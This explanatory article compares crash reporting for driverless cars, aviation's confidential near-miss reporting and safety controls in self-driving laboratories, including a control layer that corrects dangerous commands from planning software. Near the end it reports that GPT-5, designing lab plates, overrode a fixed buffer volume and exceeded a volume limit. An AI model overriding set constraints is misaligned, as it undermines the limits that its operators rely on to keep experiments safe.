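Makers of automated cars in the United States must report some collisions that leave only a dent, but nobody has a clear duty to report a bruise caused by a humanoid robot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, created the crash reporting duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order, which is addressed to named companies. Other fields can learn from the order because its terms, the data collected under it and one serious breach of it are public.

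The software in a driverless taxi controls all of the driving within the area and conditions its maker designed it for. Remote staff can give it guidance in uncertain situations. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves driving software before use, although California and some other states require permits. NHTSA therefore depends heavily on finding defects after cars are on the road, when it can still press for a recall.

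### Who must report, and which crashes count

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to the companies it lists, so individual drivers don't have to report crashes under it. The list had 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the order's renewal. They include carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, suppliers such as Nvidia, and firms that have only prototypes.

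The order covers Levels 2 to 5 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted conditions. A Level 5 car would need no driver anywhere, but nobody has built one. Like the rules for trading algorithms, the order applies regardless of the method behind the software.

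A crash counts if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver a moment earlier. The car need not even touch anything, as long as its driving contributed to the collision. What the company must do next depends on the outcome and the level of automation:

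| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

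The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. If it later learns something materially new about one of these more serious crashes, it must update its report by the middle of the following month. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can face penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

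NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the company's name, the vehicle model and the circumstances of the crash. A company can ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted conditions, and the written account of the crash. The agency removes the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

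Before June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten. The 2025 amendment replaced the one-day deadline with the five-day one and added the $1,000 threshold. It also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the industry's reporting work has fallen from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

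Consumer Reports, the consumer organisation, objected most to the removal of towing as a trigger for reporting Level 2 crashes. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a ditch, but nobody goes to hospital and the air bags don't deploy, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash, even if the car is towed. Consumer Reports also thought NHTSA had missed a chance to deal with under-reporting.

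NHTSA made no further changes in its May 2026 notice. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported the order but asked for changes, and the agency declined to add near misses, mileage or independent verification. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Otherwise, the current reporting requirement will lapse in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment.

### Why the totals are not crash rates

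Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes in which a Level 4 or 5 system was on between July 2021 and June 2025, the first four years of reporting. This is the latest official total. A private tracker, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, lists 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers, the newest about crashes in July 2026. It covers only some vehicle types and counts reports rather than crashes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For planning purposes, NHTSA now expects about 5,425 reports a year on Levels 3 to 5 and 3,704 on Level 2.

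None of these numbers indicates how dangerous the cars are. The number of reports R depends on the miles driven m, the true number of crashes per mile c, and the share of those crashes that the company finds out about, q:

R = m × c × q

Suppose that fleet A consists of robotaxis that send their sensor data to the company, while fleet B consists of privately owned cars whose maker often hears of a crash only if the owner calls. With invented numbers:

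| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (m) | 40 million | 10 million |
| Crashes per million miles (c) | 2 | 5 |
| Share the company finds out about (q) | 100% | 60% |
| Reports (R) | 80 | 30 |
| Reports per million miles | 2 | 3 |

Fleet A files more than twice as many reports as fleet B but crashes less than half as often per mile. Dividing reports by mileage ranks the two fleets correctly but still understates fleet B's crash rate. If fleet B's maker found out about only 30% of its crashes, the fleet would file 15 reports, or 1.5 per million miles, and would look safer than fleet A even after adjusting for mileage.

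*Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where NHTSA publishes the data, warns about both problems. Companies do not have to disclose their mileage or fleet size, and a manufacturer with good remote data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. The agency treats the order as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies. That is a fair defence of the order, but researchers use the data anyway because no other national database covers these crashes.

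*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows how much work it takes to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers. The institute's researchers started with reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then about a quarter of the remaining incidents, such as those off public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes to the police. Many of the others were trivial, because the old rules counted it as a crash when a car scraped its underside entering a car park.

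The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, the one company that volunteers its driverless mileage. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, so the result can depend heavily on where a fleet drives. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about what people report, but it is still much better evidence than the raw counts.

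### Cruise and the missing sentence

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. Another car had hit her and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a minor collision, but its software had not detected that a person was under the car. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.

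Cruise filed the one-day and ten-day reports that the order then required, and neither mentioned the dragging. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month, as the Products Liability Law Reporter notes. In the later settlement, NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

California's regulators had a similar experience. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the video they first received ended when the car stopped for the first time. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

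Later that October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misleading information about the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, according to Fortune (2024). The fines were small by comparison. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA settled for $1.5 million in September 2024, about 1% of the present maximum. The settlement also required a plan to improve Cruise's reporting and two years of extra reports on traffic violations and software updates, according to SFist (2024). CarPro (2024) puts the federal total at $2 million, which includes a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with prosecutors in which Cruise admitted to filing a false report. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million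 and $12 million from General Motors, which stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

The order partly worked. NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise two weeks after the crash, and Fortune (2023) reports that the agency cited two pedestrian injuries it had learned about through the order. But under a reporting duty, the regulator learns only what the company chooses to write. Cruise's ten-day report left out the same fact as its one-day report, so a longer deadline would not have helped.

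NHTSA argues that independent verification would delay crash reports, and that it already compares them with police records, news stories and complaints from the public. These comparisons work reasonably well for discovering that a crash happened, but they are less useful for learning what the software did, since the best evidence is usually in the company's own recordings. Requiring companies to hand over the unedited video and sensor logs after every serious crash would make the agency less dependent on their candour, but would also give it far more material to examine.

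### The aviation model

Aviation developed a different system after an accident in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

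The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect reports of near misses itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with funding from the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the account and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy. Before the account goes into a public database, they remove names, employers and anything else that could identify the reporter. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

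The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The system excludes those reports, and NASA refers them to the authorities. Second, if the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but a pilot with the stamped strip can avoid any fine or suspension. To qualify, the pilot must have filed within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately and must have had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not apply if the event shows that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.

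NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, many about misheard instructions, confusing charts or fatigue. The reports often include the reason for a mistake, which crash forms rarely do. But because people choose whether to report, the number of reports about a problem measures its frequency no better than NHTSA's totals do.

### Events without a crash

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, notes that the school district has reported several such incidents involving Waymo's cars. The January incident involved no crash, so NHTSA's order did not require a report. A confidential reporting system could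 have collected the assistant's account, including what the screen showed and how long the assistant had to answer.

Driverless cars have also entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, which can lead to a death even without a collision. Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that the agency gave developers until the end of July to present solutions. NHTSA can evidently learn about such hazards without crash reports, but usually because an outsider, such as a school district or a fire crew, has noticed them.

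Companies often have the records already. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise, it disclosed that the company had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, only 5 of which involved a collision. Not every conflict was a serious near miss, but the 5 collisions were far too few to reveal a pattern.

NHTSA objects to collecting near misses because of the extra work. At the agency's estimate of two hours per report, Cruise would have needed about 2,200 hours to report its pedestrian conflicts, while the whole industry now spends about 19,200 hours a year complying with the order. The objection therefore has some force against requiring a full form for every event, but much less against requiring monthly counts or full reports on a random sample.

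### Choices for any field

A simple model helps to explain why aviation treats near misses differently from accidents. Suppose that disclosing an event costs a company L in lost business and reputation. If the company hides the event, the regulator finds out anyway with probability p, and the company then pays L plus a penalty F. Honesty costs L and concealment costs p(L + F) on average, so honesty is cheaper only if:

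F > L(1 − p)/p

For a crash on a busy street, L might be $10 million and p might be 0.9, so any penalty above $1.1 million is enough. For a near miss that only the company's sensors recorded, L might be $1 million and p only 0.01. The penalty would then have to exceed $99 million, which no regulator is likely to impose for an unreported near miss. Penalties can work for visible accidents, but for near misses it is more practical to reduce L, as aviation does through anonymity, immunity and a recipient that cannot punish anyone. The model leaves out people who report because they think it is right, who are more common in a good safety culture.

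F also includes penalties other than fines, such as the loss of permits. Cruise's $1.5 million settlement was probably a minor deterrent compared with losing its permits, so a reporting duty is stronger when the authority that enforces it can also stop operations.

The trigger for a report should leave little room for argument. NHTSA uses physical impact partly because companies then make fewer judgement calls about what to report. Other fields could require a report whenever an independent control acts, such as when an exposure limit blocks a trading algorithm or a thermal fuse shuts down a reactor. This would capture many near misses automatically. It would not have captured the school bus incident, because no control acted, so people also need a way to report events that seemed wrong to them.

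A short deadline preserves evidence but produces incomplete reports, so NHTSA combines a quick report with later updates. But updates help only if someone looks for new facts, and NHTSA does not require a company to investigate further once it has reported. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, which is slow by NHTSA's standard.

NHTSA's reporting system names the company but may withhold the account of what happened, while NASA's publishes the account with names removed. A passenger deciding whether to use a robotaxi needs the company's name, but an engineer at a rival firm who wants to avoid the same fault will usually learn more from the account.

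Immunity can protect careless people along with honest ones. Aviation limits this risk by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from immunity, and it has a separate mandatory system for accidents. A field that offered immunity for everything could not punish a company like Cruise.

NASA's role would be harder to copy in fields where only a few companies operate. A pilot whose name is removed from a report could be any of hundreds of thousands, but very few firms could be behind an account of a driverless taxi passing a school bus in Austin. There are enough laboratories for anonymity to work, though academic chemistry has little accident data of any kind to build on. People who report incidents would also need a different kind of protection. Pilots fear the FAA, but a remote assistant or a robot company's safety engineer may have more to fear from an employer, and a regulator's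 promise of leniency would not protect them from that.

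## The A-Lab and accident prevention in self-driving laboratories

Software now runs some chemistry laboratories overnight. One of the best documented is the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate to make inorganic powders, such as possible battery materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a run of 353 experiments in 17 days. The robots worked well, but the software that interpreted their results was too unreliable to support the researchers' claims, and the correction took more than two years.

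### One cycle of the A-Lab

People decide what the A-Lab may look for. For this run, the researchers searched the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable but were not listed as ever having been made. They ruled out radioactive elements, mercury, arsenic and compounds likely to react with air. That left 146 candidates, from which they chose 58 whose ingredients were readily available, later dropping one.

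A model trained on more than 33,000 published procedures then looks for known compounds that resemble the target and suggests up to five sets of ingredients. A second model suggests a temperature. A robot weighs the powders into a vial, and a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls for nine minutes. After the mixture has dried, a robot arm loads it into a furnace that holds up to eight samples. The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C so that phosphate ingredients have time to react before they evaporate. It then heats the samples to the suggested temperature and holds them there for four hours.

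Once the samples have cooled, the robots grind them and measure each one with X-rays for eight minutes. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound produces a pattern of peaks. A neural network compares the measured pattern with those of known compounds and with a simulated pattern for the target. The software runs 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off, and measures confidence by the share that give the same answer. A second program adjusts the assumed crystal structures until their calculated pattern fits the measured one, which gives the proportion of each compound in the powder.

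The A-Lab counts a synthesis as successful if the target makes up more than half of the powder. If none of the first recipes succeeds, another program repeats a failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C to find out which intermediate compounds form. It combines these results with calculated energies to pick better ingredients, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of recipes. For one iron phosphate, the original route produced intermediates so stable that only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom remained to drive the last step. A new route left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

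At night, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient bottle stops the work. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Szymanski and colleagues report that exceptions occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% across the A-Lab's stations over a year and a half. A misread X-ray pattern does not stop the work, because the software treats it as an ordinary result.

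### What "high autonomy" means

Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, grade laboratories on a five-level scale adapted from the one for cars:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Carries out set tasks, such as dispensing liquids |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Also does some of the planning, such as writing a protocol |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Completes whole cycles of experiment and analysis, with human help only when something goes wrong |
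| 4 | High autonomy | Also writes its own protocols, draws conclusions and adjusts its hypotheses |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Pursues a broad research goal by itself |

They placed the A-Lab at Level 4 and found no laboratory at Level 5. They also describe a second scale, which rates hardware and software separately. Its highest software rating requires the computer to choose the experiments and set the limits of the search, but people set those limits at the A-Lab.

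Neither scale measures danger. A Level 4 laboratory that heats stable oxides may be much safer than a Level 2 laboratory that handles explosives. The levels also don't measure accuracy, because a system reaches Level 4 by drawing its own conclusions, whether or not they are correct. Tobias and Wahab credited the A-Lab with making 71–74% of its targets, a figure the correction has since reduced to 63%.

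### The claim of new materials

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton University and University College London, reviewed the published X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They praised the robots and the choice of recipes but objected to how the A-Lab team had identified the products.

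Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerns disorder. A predicted crystal may have two metals in fixed, alternating positions, but in a furnace the metals often end up sharing those positions at random, which produces a different and often well-known material. The ordered version usually gives extra X-ray peaks, but these can be weak or undetectable if the metals have similar numbers of electrons, as iron and cobalt do. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so a search for missing compounds tends to find ordered versions of materials that chemists already know in disordered form. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably these known, disordered materials.

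They also criticised the logic of the analysis. A mixture of known compounds may fit the data as well as the predicted compound does, so a good fit is not enough to show that the predicted compound was made. A chemist who claims a new material has to try to rule out the known ones, and should normally use a separate method to confirm which elements the sample contains.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They said they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the software's training data, leaving 40 successes among 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

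In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty, but the two groups still count successes differently. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of the target if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues would call many of those products different materials. The figure of 36 out of 57 is a reasonable measure of how often the A-Lab can make roughly the intended material, but it is not a count of discoveries.

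A more recent experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond one laboratory. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three were new compounds with an ordered structure that a database had predicted to be stable, and ten formed disordered versions of the prediction. For example, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium lacked the expected diffraction peak at 23.6 degrees because the molybdenum and iridium atoms had mixed. Only a more thorough search afterwards showed the researchers that three of the compounds they had made were already in the literature. People can therefore make the A-Lab's mistake about novelty too, but this group caught it before claiming a discovery.

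### When a wrong reading selects the next experiment

The A-Lab's robots mixed, heated and measured the powders much as intended, and their data were good enough for outsiders to find the mistakes. The mistakes arose in interpreting the data and checking the results. The automatic analysis tested mainly for the target material, and the people who reviewed it initially accepted too many of its conclusions.

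In an ordinary laboratory, a chemist who misreads a result can correct it later and lose little. In a closed loop the misreading also affects which experiments happen. Suppose a laboratory tries up to five recipes for each target, one at a time, and stops at the first apparent success. Each recipe has a 30% chance of working, and the software always recognises a real success but mistakes one failure in ten for a success. At each attempt, the chance of a real success is 0.30, the chance of a false one is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the chance of continuing is 0.63. Over five attempts:

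real successes = 0.30 × (1 − 0.63⁵) / 0.37 = 73% of targets

false successes = 0.07 × (1 − 0.63⁵) / 0.37 = 17% of targets

The laboratory would report that it had made 90% of its targets. With perfect analysis, it would have made 1 − 0.70⁵, or 83%. Rechecking the data later would lower the reported figure from 90% to 73%, but it would not recover the 10 percentage points between 73% and 83%, because the laboratory stopped before trying recipes that would have worked. These numbers are invented, and the calculation applies better to the A-Lab's follow-up experiments, because the lab often heats its first recipes for a target together.

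The A-Lab's memory can carry an error into later experiments. It stores every reaction it identifies between two compounds, 88 in this run, and consults the list for all later experiments. If a new recipe produces intermediates that have already led to failure, the program skips the remaining tests of that recipe. This can cut the number of experiments by up to 80%, but one misidentified intermediate could rule out good recipes for several targets. The published recount covers only successes, so it does not show how often this happened.

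When the A-Lab's software mistakes one product for another, the error mostly wastes powder and furnace time. In a laboratory that handles unstable compounds, the same error could lead the software to select an experiment that causes a fire or releases toxic gas.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Leong, Griesbach and colleagues argue that the field should deal with such risks before laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a 2024 preprint published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025, they compare the development of these laboratories to that of other autonomous technologies, particularly cars. They call for safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures.

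The comparison is useful because carmakers had to define the conditions in which their software may drive, and laboratories can likewise define the temperatures, pressures and chemicals their software may use. Laboratories also have an advantage over cars, since an experiment can often wait while someone checks it. But a laboratory can create a new hazard by mixing two substances for the first time, while the hazards on a street are broadly the same every day. A long record of safe experiments with oxides is therefore little evidence that the first experiment with a peroxide will be safe.

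Most laboratory robots cannot recognise a new hazard by themselves. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026) found in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* that most still follow fixed scripts, with little perception or ability to handle errors. The paper includes the A-Lab among its examples.

### Operating limits that correct a command

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a control layer between the planning software and the equipment, because a language model can write a procedure that is valid code but would be chemically dangerous to run. The laboratory's engineers write each operating limit as a formula h(x), where x is the state of the equipment and h must never fall below zero. For the reactor in the earlier example, which becomes dangerous above 95 °C, the formula is h = 95 − T, where T is the temperature in °C.

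A simple cut-off at 95 °C may act too late, because a vessel that is heating quickly can overshoot. *Safe-SDL* therefore limits how fast the safety margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh, which here means dT/dt ≤ γ(95 − T)

The closer the reactor is to the limit, the more slowly it may heat up. The constant γ sets how cautious the control is. If the planning software outputs a heater setting that would break this rule, the control layer replaces it with the nearest setting that follows it.

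Suppose γ is 0.1 per minute, the room is at 20 °C, and the vessel loses 0.02 °C per minute for every degree it is above room temperature. The planning software asks for enough heat to raise the temperature by 4 °C per minute if nothing were lost:

| Reactor temperature | Fastest permitted rise per minute | Heat loss per minute | Highest permitted setting | Setting applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 3.5 °C | 0.8 °C | 4.3 | 4.0 |
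| 80 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.2 °C | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 90 °C | 0.5 °C | 1.4 °C | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 95 °C | 0 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At 60 °C, the request goes through unchanged. At 95 °C, the heater only replaces the heat the vessel loses, so the temperature stops rising.

This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the reactor. If the reaction starts to add 2.5 °C per minute at 90 °C and the model omits this heat, the reactor passes 95 °C in less than two minutes while the control layer applies settings that it calculates to be safe. Even a correct model might not help, because the vessel loses only about 1.5 °C per minute and would keep warming with the heater off. The reactor would need active cooling, or a temperature limit low enough to keep the reaction from running away. The method is therefore well suited to familiar equipment but much less suited to the unknown chemistry that self-driving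 laboratories often explore.

*Safe-SDL* also requires a series of checks before each physical step. The system records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests the result against the limits. It then carries out the step and confirms the outcome. If a check fails, the system aborts the step and returns to the previous state. The idea comes from databases, which can undo an incomplete transaction. A laboratory cannot unmix two chemicals, so most of the protection has to come from the earlier checks.

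The evidence for the framework is mostly indirect. *Safe-SDL* examines existing laboratory software that uses similar principles and reports that current language models make significant errors on LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety knowledge. These errors are a good reason not to rely on the model's judgement, but they do not show how many accidents the proposed controls would prevent.

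### A robot that looks and sniffs before it acts

Mobile robots at the University of Liverpool carry samples between instruments, generally without checking that the previous step went to plan. Their laser scanners can detect a person or a wall but may miss a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested another safeguard by giving a real robot cameras and organic vapour sensors.

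While the robot drives, a camera films the floor up to 0.7 metres ahead and a gas sensor covers about a metre around it. The robot stops if a small neural network detects a hazard in the image or if the vapour reading is above a threshold. A larger model that connects images with text then labels the problem, for example as a spill. If the label is on a list of dangerous ones, the robot sends a person the image and readings and waits for permission to continue. Before picking anything up, the robot makes similar checks from a fixed position.

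The researchers used two image models because false alarms are disruptive in a laboratory meant to run unattended. The small network is better at detecting that something is wrong, while the larger one can identify the problem if given a list of possibilities.

Veeramani and colleagues staged hazards during a real sequence of tasks for X-ray measurement. The complete system detected every hazard and raised no false alarms, and its combined sensors were more accurate than the individual sensors were on average. The test was limited, so the system's failure rate could still be substantial. By the rule used earlier for robots, even 100 staged hazards without a miss would show only that the system misses fewer than about 3% of similar hazards. Real accidents may also look different from staged ones.

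The driving procedure may also have a weakness. A leak of colourless vapour would stop the robot, but the larger image model makes the final decision, so the robot could set off again if the camera showed nothing dangerous. Requiring a person's approval whenever the vapour reading stays high would be safer.

### Records that separate one fault from another

When a reactor overheats, the software may have set an unsafe temperature, the safety controls may have failed to block that setting, or the heater may have failed to follow a correct command. Each fault needs a different repair, and an ordinary temperature log may not show which one occurred.

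*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a record that would let an investigator replay the sequence from proposal to outcome. Every observation, proposed action, safety decision, command and device reply becomes a separate entry, with a time and a link to the entry that led to it. The record includes how far the clocks of different instruments disagree, because messages may not arrive in the order the events happened. It also marks measurements that are missing or out of date, so that an investigator can tell whether the software ignored a warning or never received one.

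The record would also include every action that the safety controls blocked, but people outside the laboratory would not learn of these near misses unless a reporting scheme like aviation's encouraged or required staff to share them.

This is still mostly a design. Zhang and colleagues have built an initial version of the control software, but they have not yet trained the model that would choose the actions or completed safety tests on real equipment. The record would not have settled the A-Lab dispute, because it shows what the software concluded but not whether the conclusion was right. In that dispute, the published raw X-ray data was enough for other chemists to check the conclusion.

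### What is known about accidents

Explosions, fires and toxic exposures have killed people in conventional laboratories, but nobody knows how common serious accidents are in academic chemistry. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* notes that major incidents happen regularly and that little is known about why. Without an accident rate for conventional laboratories, there is no baseline for judging whether automated ones are safer.

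The small number of automated laboratories makes a record without accidents even less informative. Suppose a conventional laboratory has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and 100 automated laboratories have each run for three years. The chance that none of them had had a serious accident would be 74% if automation made no difference to the risk, and 55% if automation doubled it. Even if laboratories reported every accident, there would therefore probably be no reports in either case.

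The A-Lab's 3.9% exception rate comes from systematic records, so it is more useful than no figure at all. But it measures reliability more than safety, because it combines trivial jams with any events that could have hurt someone. Laboratories could make such figures much more informative by reporting spills, overheating and blocked commands separately.

There is still a good case that automation protects people. A robot can handle hot crucibles and fine powders while people stay outside the room, and it does not get tired. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia describe a possible future laboratory that only robots enter, while people supervise from elsewhere. Tobias and Wahab think laboratories can overcome the safety and security concerns if they act early, keep people ultimately accountable and protect their systems from hackers.

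The argument is strongest for routine exposure to known hazards. It is weaker for repairs, because people still have to go in, as they do with factory robots. Removing the chemist also removes someone who might smell a leak or notice a mixture getting too hot. The student who answers the A-Lab's alerts from bed can check the cameras but would not smell a leak.

Speed also affects the number of accidents. Sisson reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If each automated experiment were one-tenth as likely to start a fire as a manual one, a laboratory that ran 100 times as many would still have ten times as many fires. Fewer people would be standing next to them, but others might be in the building.

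In their July 2026 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write that safety, governance, trust and verification had been among their "cross-cutting afterthoughts". The A-Lab correction is now among their main pieces of evidence on trust and verification. Their safety concerns include the possible misuse of laboratories that customers can operate remotely. They argue that systems can now produce candidate discoveries faster than anyone can verify them. They found no case in which a system had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help.

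The roadmap covers two years. The first year focuses on technical interfaces and the groundwork for verification, and most of the governance work comes in the second. The network behind the roadmap is voluntary and cannot make a laboratory follow it. This is a particular limitation with private companies, which are building robotic laboratories faster than public programmes can. The companies named in the roadmap include Lila Sciences, which has raised about half a billion dollars, and Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in its first round. According to the roadmap, several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence that their systems work. Outsiders could check the A-Lab's claims only because its researchers had published their data.

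## Biology laboratories run by AI agents

Most of the A-Lab's hazards arise when something goes wrong, such as a spill or a jammed rack. A biology experiment can be dangerous even when it succeeds, for instance by producing a toxin. In 2026 two research teams described biology laboratories run by AI agents built on language models. Neither team made anything dangerous, but they gave their agents very different amounts of freedom.

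### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by sending instructions. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to one that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues used this system to make protein without living cells. Each reaction combines the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA that encodes the protein and ingredients such as salts, amino acids and an energy source. The objective function was the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein, a standard test protein whose glow shows how much of it a reaction has made.

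GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four wells per mixture, and the remaining wells held controls and calibration samples. Software checked the design and translated it into instructions for the robots, which combined the ingredients, kept the plate warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote its interpretation in a laboratory notebook and designed the next round.

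OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports tests of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give those totals for the whole six-month project and count 480 plates in the six rounds. The cost of making the protein fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422, and a litre of mixture produced 27% more protein.

GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the improvement. The largest gain came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. The team had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly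 similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had suggested one of his main cost savings before it saw his paper. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, because the mixtures produced less protein in the robots' plates. All the researchers work or used to work for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which funded the project.

### What the software checked and what people did

The team validated designs with Pydantic, a software library that checks data against a required format. A valid design had to use the right plate layout, include controls, repeat each mixture four times and contain only available ingredients in permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed.

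Two flawed plates passed the checks and went to the robots. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the total above the 20-microlitre limit. The team then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted units wrongly, and every well received only glucose and ribose. The error rate of two plates in 480, about 0.4%, is low, but it includes only the serious flaws that people noticed afterwards. It also reflects both GPT-5 and the checks, since the software had already rejected other designs.

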